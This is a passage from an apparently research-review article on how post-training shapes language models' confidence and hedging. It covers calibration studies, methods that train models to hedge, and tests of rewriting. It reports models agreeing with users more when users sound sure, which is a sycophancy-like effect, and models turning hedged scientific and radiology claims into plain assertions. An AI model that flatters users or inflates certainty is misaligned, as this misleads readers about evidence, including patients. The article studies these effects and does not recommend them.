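The model's stated confidence was 5 points too high before training and 15 points too high afterwards, but after training it is a better guide than the model's token probability, which is now 30 points too high. Tian and colleagues report a change of this kind in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose token probabilities generally became less well calibrated after RLHF.

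*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, August 2026) compared three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions on three sets of multiple-choice questions. In all nine comparisons, stated confidence was higher after tuning and the probabilities were concentrated on fewer options. Llama 3.1's average stated confidence on school science questions rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

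After tuning, token probabilities were less well calibrated in all nine comparisons, but stated confidence was better calibrated in six. Higher stated confidence after tuning is not always overconfidence, because some base models had stated far less confidence than their accuracy justified. The Qwen base model, for example, answered 85.2% of the common-sense questions correctly but gave an average confidence of 27.4%.

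Unlike in Tian and colleagues' study, the stated numbers were never better calibrated than the token probabilities, though the two tied once. The models were much smaller than GPT-4, and the researchers could read the probability of each option directly. The two studies are still consistent, because tuning narrowed the gap between the two calibration errors in eight of the nine comparisons.

Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations for each answer and measured how similar they were. The explanations became more alike after tuning in all nine comparisons, although the share of distinct word pairs rose in some and fell in others. This would fit the idea that tuning makes a model write in one register, but the measures don't isolate hedges, so the change could be in other wording. In one published example, Mistral's base model and its tuned version each give five explanations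 of why the smell of perfume spreads through a classroom. None of the ten contains a hedge, which is reasonable for such an easy question.

### Following one model through each stage

A comparison between a base model and a finished one can't show which step of post-training made the difference. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested the saved versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, with 22,267 factual questions. They called an answer confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column below is calculated from their figures:

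| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% (63 answers) | 4% |
| Supervised finetuning | 13.25% | 1.16% (258) | 8% |
| Preference tuning | 21.29% | 2.79% (621) | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.62% | 3.83% (852) | 13% |

The model made more confident errors partly because it was confident more often, but its confident answers also became about three times as likely to be wrong. The exact ratios are uncertain because another of the study's tables lists 38 confident errors for the same Llama base model, not 63.

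The increase in expressed certainty began with supervised finetuning, before the model had learned from any comparison between answers. It continued in the last stage, where the reward came from programs that check whether an answer is correct. Annotators' dislike of hedges can't directly explain the changes at those two stages.

A second series of models, based on Mistral 7B, shows how answer length can distort this measure. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised finetuning and then rose to 655 after preference tuning. The finetuned model had started to answer in longer phrases or full sentences. Words such as "the" and "official" have many natural alternatives, so they lower the average probability of an answer even when the model gives the fact itself a high probability. Huang and colleagues therefore also measured uncertainty on the first token of each answer alone, and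 it fell at every stage in both series.

All of these figures measure internal confidence. The prompt required the answer alone, so the replies could not include hedges. The results show that post-training makes a model's probabilities more extreme, but not how it changes the wording of an ordinary reply.

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, followed four open series of models through post-training with a different test. The study, from July 2026 and revised in October, asked models about 20 everyday decisions, such as what to name a cat. One version of the question ended "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" and another "Luna is the better choice, right?" The models could reply only yes or no. Parikh defines the confidence gap as

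$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“maybe?”}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{“right?”})$$

Across 106 models, the average was 68% agreement after "maybe?" and 41% after "right?", a gap of about 27 points. In the four open series, the gap in percentage points was:

| Series | Base | Supervised finetuning | Preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | −3 | +7 | +18 | +13 |
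| Olmo 3 7B | +5 | +10 | +7 | +10 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −4 | +13 | +30 | +22 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 | not tested | not tested | +28 |

Every final model had a gap clearly different from zero, but no base model did. The gap measures how much the model's agreement depends on how sure the user sounds. Despite its name, it doesn't measure how confident the model is or sounds.

Part of the gap may arise because "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be better, and a model could sensibly say yes to that for both names. The base models also received the question as plain text, while the later versions received it in a chat format. In the other versions of the test, Tülu's base model gave a clear yes or no only about half the time, so some of the change may reflect learning to answer the question at all.

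In the three series with a finetuned version to test, the gap was already present after supervised finetuning. Together with the Tülu results from Huang and colleagues, this supports a broader claim than DeVilling's, that post-training as a whole, and not only preference training, changes how models handle certainty. Imitating example answers could have a similar effect, especially if those answers contain more boosters than hedges, as Ulmer and colleagues found in three of the four instruction datasets they examined.

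Neither study counted hedges in free answers at each stage, which would be the most direct test of the rival explanation.

### Selecting a register or creating one

A defender of the genre explanation could reply that a base model has already learned to write like an encyclopedia, a forum user and a textbook, and that post-training may simply select one of these registers. The formula for the ideal result of preference training partly supports this reply, since the reward only multiplies the probability the starting model already gives each answer. Training can therefore make a rare register the usual one, but it can't easily produce one that the starting model almost never uses.

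The change Zhou and colleagues found is consistent with selection, because the base models already used both hedges and boosters. Miao and Ungar's steering experiments are also consistent with selection, because a direction taken from a base model controlled stated confidence in both that model and its tuned version. But neither study varied the pretraining data.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) varied the pretraining data, though they tracked the format of mathematical solutions and not their tone. They pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures that included solutions in three recognisable formats, two in computer code and one in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. The models quickly settled on one format and almost stopped using the others.

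Models sometimes settled on a format other than the one they used most at the start. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, then switched almost entirely to the second, which was more accurate. A new model pretrained on twice as much of the first format began with similar proportions but settled on the first format, and its final accuracy was lower. A model with a billion parameters ended up using ordinary language most, although it had used that format least at the start.

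If tone works the same way, both explanations are partly right. The pretraining mixture would supply the registers and influence which one the reward reinforces. A register's share of the training data would then poorly predict the finished model's tone. The model could end up writing like Wikipedia, for example, even though Wikipedia makes up less than 1% of the text.

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning rarely taught this habit to models whose base models almost never used the word, although many people had assumed that it was the source. They examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning directly from such base models. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 models still used "wait" less than 0.05 times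 per 1,000 tokens, including one that wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens.

Training on text that contains the word had a very different effect. Of 14 models finetuned on written-out reasoning, 13 began using the word, although their base models had not. The other model often began sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, so finetuning can also give a model a habit that looks like hedging.

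In Olmo 3, which already used "wait", reinforcement learning raised the rate from about 5 to nearly 13 uses per 1,000 tokens. When the researchers planted arithmetic errors in half-finished solutions, Olmo 3's revision words were a more sensitive sign of an error after reinforcement learning than before, but the model also used them more readily. A different training recipe removed "wait" from a model that had learned it in finetuning. So even if post-training only selects existing words, it can change how often a model uses them and what a reader can infer from them.

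These experiments are more useful as a template for studying tone than as direct evidence about it. They rewarded correct answers, not pleasing people, and "wait" is not a hedge on a claim. Hedges and boosters are also common in almost any pretraining data, so it would be hard to find a base model that has never learned them.

Researchers could test whether preference training selects a tone from the pretraining data or creates a new one by varying the genre mixture and holding preference training fixed. If the models still hedged at different rates, the mixture would have a lasting influence. If they all sounded the same, the result would be ambiguous, because preference training might have created a new tone or selected one that all the mixtures contained. The researchers would then need to remove text with that tone from one mixture and see whether preference training could still produce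 it.

A test that takes less compute would use existing models. If preference training applies the same penalty to hedges everywhere, the odds of a hedge should fall by the same factor in every context. In the invented example, hedging falls from 22.75% to 3.8% after a forum-like prompt and from 5.9% to 0.8% after an encyclopedia-like one, so the model still hedges more than four times as often after the forum-like prompt. A tuned model that hedged equally often after both prompts would seem to have acquired a tone that doesn't depend on the kind of text in the prompt. Researchers would also have to check the reward model's scores in each context, since it might penalise hedges more in casual answers than in formal ones.

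Researchers could also measure how probable a tuned model's answers are under the base model when the prompt strongly suggests an encyclopedia or a question-and-answer site. High probabilities would mean that the base model had already learned the register of those answers. To test what ordinary web pages and books taught the model, they should use a version saved before midtraining, which can add worked reasoning. In Olmo 3, Kou and colleagues found 0.04 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens before midtraining and 4.03 after it.

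## Training models to hedge when they are unsure

Developers can change the tone a model picks up from its pretraining data by training it to sound surer when it is likely to be right and less sure when it is likely to be wrong. Unlike steering a model's activations while it writes, this changes the model itself. The results show that a default tone is easy to change. In one experiment, two and a half hours of finetuning turned a model that seldom hedged into one that qualified nearly every answer.

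### Stating confidence in arithmetic

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) taught GPT-3 to follow each answer with a confidence level such as "61%" or "medium". For each type of arithmetic problem, they used the share that GPT-3 solved as the target confidence. They then finetuned it on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems.

The model's ratings were also useful on some very different questions, such as naming any prime number below 208. On these questions, their mean squared error was 22.0, compared with 34.1 for a constant rating. On multiplication and division, the ratings were no better than a constant one (15.5 against 15.3).

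Two results suggest that finetuning mostly taught GPT-3 to report information it already had. With 50 examples in its prompt and no finetuning, it was almost as well calibrated. And when Lin and colleagues used names for the confidence levels, meaningless ones worked slightly better than words like "lowest" and "highest", so the model's calibration didn't depend on the meanings it had learned for those words in pretraining.

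### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Lin and colleagues needed the right answers to create their training labels. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that doesn't need them, called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). It trains a model to hedge according to how consistently it gives an answer, whether or not the answer is correct.

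The method first samples several answers to a question, ten in these experiments. It normally then breaks each answer into claims, but the researchers skipped this step because at least 98% of the answers made only one claim. The confidence of a claim is the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it. A table based on psychological studies matches this confidence to a phrase, from "impossible" to "certain", and a second language model rewrites the answer to include the phrase. The researchers then finetune the original model on the rewritten answers.

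Suppose a model answers the question about the settlement of New Zealand ten times:

| Century given | Samples | Agreement among the other nine | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth | 4 | 3 of 9 (0.33) | Somewhat doubtful |
| Thirteenth | 3 | 2 of 9 (0.22) | Unlikely |
| Tenth | 2 | 1 of 9 (0.11) | Almost impossible |
| Fourteenth | 1 | 0 of 9 (0) | Impossible |

All ten answers go into the training data. Four of them would read something like "It is somewhat doubtful that Polynesian voyagers settled New Zealand in the ninth century." If the researchers kept only the most common answer, the model would learn to give that date every time, and its internal confidence in it would rise. Keeping all ten preserves the mix of dates and changes only the wording.

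The thirteenth century is the right answer, but the model would learn to call it unlikely because it seldom gives that date. If all ten samples had given the ninth century, the method would have labelled all of them "certain". Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained this way can still be confidently wrong.

### Faithfulness and accuracy after FUT

To measure faithfulness, Eikema and colleagues compared how certain each claim a sounds, D(a), with the model's confidence in it, C(a). For an answer y with a set of claims A(y), the score is

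$$F(y) = 1 - \frac{1}{|A(y)|}\sum_{a \in A(y)} |D(a) - C(a)|$$

A plain assertion about the ninth century sounds fully certain, so D is 1. The model's confidence in the claim is 0.33, so the assertion scores 0.33. "Somewhat doubtful" corresponds to a probability of about 0.35, so the hedged version scores 0.98. The researchers then average the scores within ten bands of confidence and give each band equal weight. A model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5 overall, because each claim's score equals the model's confidence in it, and confidence averages 0.5 across the bands.

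The first two columns of figures below are for the original models on PopQA, and the last two are for models finetuned with the hedge woven into the sentence or added at the end:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt asking for uncertainty | Hedge woven in | Hedge added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

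Asking the original models to express uncertainty helped only a little. They added hedges, but the hedges didn't match how consistent their answers were. Finetuning on answers that included hedges helped far more, and the benefit carried over to other questions. The 13B model, trained only on PopQA, scored 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA. Replacing the phrases with a different set, such as "doubtful" and "good chance", gave a score of 0.80, so the method doesn't depend on one list of hedges.

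Finetuning made the 13B model slightly less accurate. The share of its answers that contained the correct name fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA, from 44.7% to 41.4% on Natural Questions and from 66.1% to 65.7% on TriviaQA. The drop looks larger when the finetuned model is compared with the original model prompted to express uncertainty, which scored 48.0% on Natural Questions. Some of that difference may come from longer answers that mention more names. The test checked only whether the correct name appeared, so an answer that named the right director but called that person an impossible answer would have counted as correct.

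Such answers may not be rare, since the finetuned 13B model described its own answer as "impossible" or "almost impossible" on 54% of the PopQA questions. Most of its answers were wrong, so low confidence was appropriate. But "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us" sounds like a confident denial, whereas a person who knew so little would say "I don't know" or offer a best guess. The faithfulness score counts "impossible" as a probability near zero, so this wording scores well even though a reader could easily misunderstand it.

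FUT also made 94 of the 932 test answers less faithful. The largest drops came where the model had been consistent and now hedged too much. In the 50 answers with the lowest scores, the model often hedged too little, and "very likely" appeared about twice as often as in the whole test.

### Scoring stated confidence

A developer who knows the right answers can train a model's stated confidence to match its chance of being correct. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with an adapted version of the Brier score, a long-established way of judging probability forecasts. The method requires only a record of whether each of the model's answers was right, so the developer doesn't have to supply a target confidence for each question.

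The model answers a question and then completes the phrase "Confidence:" with a whole number from 0 to 100. Before choosing, it gives each number i a probability qᵢ. The loss is

$$\ell(q, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Stating 99% confidence in a wrong answer costs 0.98, while stating 5% costs only 0.0025.

It is easy to show that honest reporting gives the best average score. Suppose the model has a chance η of being right and always states confidence c, written as a fraction. Its average loss is

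$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta)$$

The stated confidence doesn't affect the last term. The first term is zero only when c equals η, so the loss is lowest when the model states its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, the average loss is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. If the model spreads its probability over several numbers, its loss is the weighted average of their losses, so it does best by putting all the probability on the number closest to η. Li and colleagues prove this.

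Squaring the error is essential. If the loss were the distance between c and y, the same model's average loss would be 0.42 if it honestly stated 70% and 0.30 if it stated 100%. Training would then push it to claim complete certainty whenever it was more likely right than wrong.

The theorem describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach. The score also can't give a model information it lacks. If nothing inside the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is state its average accuracy every time.

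Li and colleagues trained three models on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require several steps of reasoning, and tested them on four other sets. The table gives the calibration error (ECE) before and after training:

| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.677 → 0.103 |
| TriviaQA | 0.190 → 0.039 | 0.430 → 0.355 | 0.372 → 0.174 |
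| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.190 → 0.128 | 0.131 → 0.130 | 0.293 → 0.213 |
| StrategyQA (implicit reasoning) | 0.147 → 0.139 | 0.220 → 0.182 | 0.281 → 0.182 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.377 → 0.196 | 0.479 → 0.348 | 0.575 → 0.272 |

Calibration improved on every set, but unevenly. Qwen's confidence ratings were still far too high or too low on HotpotQA, even though it had trained on questions of that kind. On StrategyQA, Ministral's calibration error fell by about a third as its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but its ratings were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.515.

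In a further test, the most relevant one for tone, the researchers asked the trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words. It wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken", and GPT-4o converted each one to a percentage. The average calibration error was 0.148, compared with 0.191 for the original model under the same prompt, and the AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.682. Training on numbers therefore also improved the calibration of the model's wording on average, though calibration on StrategyQA got worse. Because the prompt asked for uncertainty, the test doesn't show whether the model would hedge more accurately in ordinary use.

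### Rewarding what a reader can predict

FUT and ConfTuner were designed for short answers to single questions. A long answer makes many claims, and its hedges are useful only if readers draw the right conclusions from them. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore rewarded a model based on how well a reader could make predictions after reading its text.

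Their method starts with a trivia question, such as which band won a certain prize, and asks the model for a paragraph on the subject. A reader then sees the paragraph and the question and gives a probability to each possible answer. The reward is

$$R = \ln f(x, z)_y$$

where x is the question, z is the paragraph, and f(x, z)_y is the probability the reader gives to the correct answer y. It is −0.11 if the reader gives the correct answer 90%, −1.20 for 30% and −4.61 for 1%. Like the Brier score, this reward is highest on average when the stated probabilities are the true ones. A paragraph that makes the reader sure of a wrong answer does much worse than one that presents several options with honest odds.

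Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, finetuning and then reinforcement learning. To create the finetuning data, the model wrote many paragraphs on each subject, and another language model combined them into a summary that reflected how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs identified the band as Alt-J and 5% as Blur, the summary would express about 90% confidence in Alt-J and mention Blur as a possibility. The reinforcement learning stage used the reader's reward. This order makes sense because Kou and colleagues found that finetuning readily introduces new verbal habits, whereas reinforcement learning seldom does.

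In this method, a hedge means whatever the reader takes it to mean, so no fixed table of phrases is needed. But during training a neural network stood in for human readers, because asking people would have been too slow and expensive. The model may therefore have learned phrases that this network interprets well, such as explicit percentages, even if people would prefer something else.

The method also worked with human readers. Their predictions were at least as accurate as those of people who read text from a model trained only to be factually correct, and much better calibrated. The researchers told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the result applies best to people who rely heavily on the model.

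Training only on trivia questions also improved calibration on science and biomedical questions, as judged by simulated readers, and in biographies of 500 people. The biographies were more accurate too, but Band and colleagues attribute this partly to the model making vaguer claims. Its biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne expressed certainty only about Byrne's "profound impact" on the sport, which would be hard to disprove. It gave 90% confidence that Byrne had won awards including the Loeb Award, a business journalism prize, and suggested that Byrne, who is South African, might have come from Ireland or Scotland.

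Pretraining data surely contains phrases like "I estimate with 75% confidence", but biographies full of them must be rare there, since encyclopedias, forums and research articles don't read that way. A model's tone is therefore not limited to the genres in its pretraining data, at least when finetuning supplies examples of a new one.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says the version released on October 29, 2026 organises the guidance around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

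The update also removed most of the detailed style guidance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. This could conflict with honesty about uncertainty if users like assertive answers as much as the raters in Hosking and colleagues' study did. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

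In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) told models to mention uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, especially if a mistake could have serious consequences. It told them to use everyday phrases such as "I think" or "I'm not sure" and to avoid percentages unless someone asked for them. It also counted unnecessary hedging as a fault. For example, it treated "If I remember correctly" as a minor flaw in front of a widely published code that the model had recalled correctly.

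OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes. A confident right answer was best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, worst of all, a confident wrong answer. This order seems sensible, but it doesn't settle when a model should hedge. The table below assigns invented values to the five outcomes in two ways, both of which follow OpenAI's order:

| Outcome | First set of values | Second set of values |
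|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Confident and wrong | −1 | −1 |

With the first set, a model should hedge when its chance of being right is between about 38% and 71%, give no answer below that range, and answer confidently above it. With the second set, it should never hedge, because either silence or a confident answer always has a higher expected value. A developer training a model on such a ranking would have to choose the numbers, which could affect the model's tone more than the ranking itself.

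Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models with the principles and rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers still have to turn broad guidance of either kind into training examples and rewards. The less the guidance specifies about wording, the more a model's wording can presumably reflect habits learned from other training data.

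These documents state aims, and the models may behave differently. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and OpenAI gave the same warning in the 2025 version. Eikema and colleagues cite research showing that even strong commercial models often sound confident about answers they give inconsistently. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o for its confidence, the calibration error was 0.053 on school mathematics, 0.261 on HotpotQA and 0.313 on TruthfulQA. These tests predate the October 2026 Model Spec, so they don't measure how well OpenAI's newest models follow it.

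If a developer teaches a model to hedge and then applies ordinary preference training with a reward model that penalises hedges, the model could start to hedge less.

### Could trained hedges become another habit?

In the Classical Chinese histories, officials say "this foolish minister does not know" out of politeness. A finetuned model might likewise write "it is unlikely that" because its training examples used that phrase for certain topics, regardless of what it knows.

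Some of the evidence supports this worry. Lin and colleagues assigned the same confidence to every problem of the same type, so GPT-3 could do well in training just by recognising the type. After finetuning, it seemed to state a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in the training data. A model that had learned a general way of reporting its uncertainty should have been able to use the numbers in between.

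Li and colleagues also trained a Llama model to rate GPT-4o's answers. Its ratings had an average calibration error of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own. The Llama model had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have based its well-calibrated ratings on the question, the answer and what it had learned about the subject. A model might rate its own answers in the same way, without using information about the internal state that produced them.

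But topic alone can't explain all the results. When Eikema and colleagues sampled several answers about who directed the film *Anything Else*, the finetuned model usually called Woody Allen "very likely" and called a different answer "almost impossible". A habit tied to the topic would have produced the same hedge for both. The model may have judged how well each name fitted the film, but that requires some knowledge of films. Lin and colleagues also found that simple cues, such as the size of the numbers in a problem, couldn't account for GPT-3's calibration.

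A clearer test would change what a model knows while keeping the questions the same. Researchers could train a model with FUT, choose several hundred facts it is unsure about, and teach it half of them through additional documents, much as Slocum and colleagues taught false ones. If the hedges depend on the model's knowledge, it should switch from "unlikely" to "very likely" for the facts it has learned and keep its original hedges for the others. The documents would need to mix hedged and unhedged statements of each fact, or the model might sound surer only because it copied their tone.

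## What happens when a finished model rewrites text in another genre

How certain a model sounds when it answers a question may depend on its knowledge of the subject as well as its habits of phrasing. Knowledge matters much less when the model rewrites a text, because the source already contains the claim and its level of certainty. If a model turns "this drug may slow the disease" into "this drug slows the disease", the extra certainty comes from the model. Researchers can also ask for the same claim in different genres to test whether a genre cue still affects how certain the model sounds after post-training.

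### Measuring certainty distortion

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, call such a change certainty distortion. If c(x) is how certain a text sounds, from 0 to 1, the change between an original text and a model's version is

$$\delta = c(x_{\text{model}}) - c(x_{\text{original}})$$

The certainty distortion rate is the share of rewritten texts whose certainty changed (δ is not zero). If a model makes 40 of 100 sentences more certain and 20 less certain, the rate is 60%, and the model raises certainty twice as often as it lowers it.

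Belem and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts and rate which was more confident on a five-point scale. It judged each pair in both orders without being told which text was the original. If the two verdicts favored different texts, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers did not calculate c directly because existing classifiers that score one sentence at a time gave nearly all confident sentences the same high score. One classifier gave 0.997 to a sentence in which findings "suggested" something and 0.999 to a version in which they "strongly support" it.

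To check the judge, 129 people compared texts from a set of 240 pairs. Their agreement was low, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge's rank correlation with the annotators' average was 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The judge is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the average reader, but individual readers may read a sentence quite differently.

The judge also reports some changes in certainty where there should be none. In a preliminary test with a slightly different prompt, it detected 99 of 100 deliberate decreases in certainty and 91 of 100 deliberate increases. Of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, it rated the new version more certain in nine and less certain in four. An error rate of about 13% is too low to explain most of the results for scientific text, but it could account for much of the lowest medical results.

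### Scientific findings and radiology reports

The scientific test used 397 single-sentence findings from research papers. Five models paraphrased each finding and also rewrote it as a *New York Times* journalist would. The medical test used 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they sounded uncertain. The models paraphrased these and also simplified them for patients. The table shows how often the certainty changed:

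| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-ray reports, paraphrased | X-ray reports, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of these changes were small. When Belem and colleagues counted only pairs in which one text was "clearly" more certain, the rate for news fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. Four of the five models still made more clear increases in certainty than clear decreases.

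Belem and colleagues suggest that medical rates were lower because a model may have seen similar scientific claims in pretraining and may reuse familiar wording, whereas it has no prior information about a particular patient. The instructions could also explain some of the gap. The prompt for paraphrasing scientific findings included an instruction to avoid copying phrases from the original, which practically forces models to replace its hedges. The prompt for paraphrasing X-ray reports had no such instruction, and the one for simplifying them included instructions to preserve all clinical information and add no interpretations.

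Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. In the scientific tasks, three of the five raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4 nano and Llama were roughly balanced. In the medical tasks, four raised it at least 1.5 times as often, and Llama mostly lowered it.

Averaged over the five models, paraphrasing a finding raised certainty in 26.7% of cases and lowered it in 23.9%. Rewriting it as news raised certainty in 39.7% and lowered it in 24.6%. Asking for a newspaper style therefore made increases more common and left the rate of decreases almost unchanged. This is good evidence that a genre cue still affects expressed certainty after post-training, as the mixture formula predicts for a base model.

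### The wording of science journalism

One original finding reads, "These studies provide evidence that treatment of growth factors can be used" to make amputation wounds regenerate. Claude's news version begins "Scientists have discovered that", and Gemini's begins "Researchers have discovered that". Both sound like real science journalism and present evidence for a claim as an established fact. GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence", and the news prompt affected its certainty much less.

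Journalistic convention probably explains part of the increase, but the models seem to change certainty more often than journalists do. The same judge found a change in certainty in only 23.9% of real news sentences about the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists had other aims and more context than a single sentence, and not all of them wrote for *The New York Times*.

Brevity explains another part, since shorter outputs were more likely to sound more certain, but the effect of the news prompt remained after the researchers controlled for length. Several models still raised certainty in about half of the news sentences that were within one word of the original's length.

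The size of the genre effect depends on the measure. According to the judge, rewriting text as news changed its certainty 5 to 27 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. With a classifier that scores sentences separately, the difference was only 2 to 8 points. That classifier is poor at detecting increases in certainty, so the judge's figures are probably closer to the truth, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

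### Larger models

Belem and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with larger models. The shares of decreases below are calculated from their figures:

| Model | News: raised | News: lowered | X-ray paraphrase: raised | X-ray paraphrase: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
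| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% | 11.4% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

When writing news, the largest GPT model, GPT-5.4, lowered certainty twice as often as it raised it. When paraphrasing X-ray reports, it raised certainty almost six times as often as it lowered it. A general preference for confident wording can't easily explain both results. GPT-5.4 may have learned to associate science journalism with more cautious wording than Claude or Gemini did, or its post-training may have taught it to be careful with scientific claims in particular.

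The judge was a GPT-5.4 model and might have favoured its own family's wording. But the separate classifier also found that GPT-5.4 mini lowered certainty in news more often than it raised it.

### Repeated paraphrases

Small increases in certainty can build up when a model repeatedly rewrites its own output. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence five times in a row and compared every version with the original. Most of the change in scientific findings came in the first paraphrase, but increases kept accumulating in X-ray reports. Claude Haiku had raised certainty in 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty stayed roughly constant.

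In one chain of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". The X-ray sentences had about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words as the scientific ones, so there were more to remove. This may be why the increases continued, though the researchers did not test it.

Distortion also rose by 9% to 20% when the models always chose the most likely next word. Most of the additional changes were increases in certainty, as one would expect if a plain assertion is usually more likely than a hedge.

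These results also matter for pretraining, because developers now train models on trillions of tokens of web text that another model has rewritten. Belem and colleagues' test on whole documents comes closest to that situation. When models paraphrased or summarised 500 research abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Nobody has checked the whole-document method against human ratings, so these figures are less reliable than those for single sentences. If they are roughly right, rewritten training text will contain more plain assertions than the originals.

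### Asking models to preserve certainty

Users can reduce these distortions with explicit instructions. Belem and colleagues added three to the scientific prompts: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and keep the original's degree of certainty. Together, these instructions lowered the average distortion rate from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

The first two instructions reduced increases and decreases in certainty about equally. Only the third largely removed the tilt towards greater certainty. The models can therefore follow a request about certainty, but they don't treat certainty as part of the meaning unless someone mentions it.

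About 40% of the outputs still differed from the original. The changes now went in both directions about equally often, so some of them may come from the ordinary imprecision of paraphrase or the judge's tendency to find small differences.

### How closely models reproduce a genre

If a finished model wrote each genre as people do, its news articles would sound about as certain as real ones. Researchers have tested this with the grammatical features that Biber uses to distinguish registers. Biber's analysis combines 67 features into a few dimensions. The first runs from "involved" text, such as conversation, to "informational" text, such as reports. Hedges, modal verbs of possibility ("may", "could"), emphatic words, contractions and verbs like "think" move a text towards the involved end, while nouns and long words move it towards the informational end.

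Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of 500 British texts from many genres. They then compared each model's continuation with the rest of the original. Human writing also shifts within a text, so they measured a model's shift on each dimension d against that variation:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{v_{\text{human}} - v_{\text{model}}}}{\mathrm{SE}(v_{\text{second half}} - v_{\text{first half}})}$$

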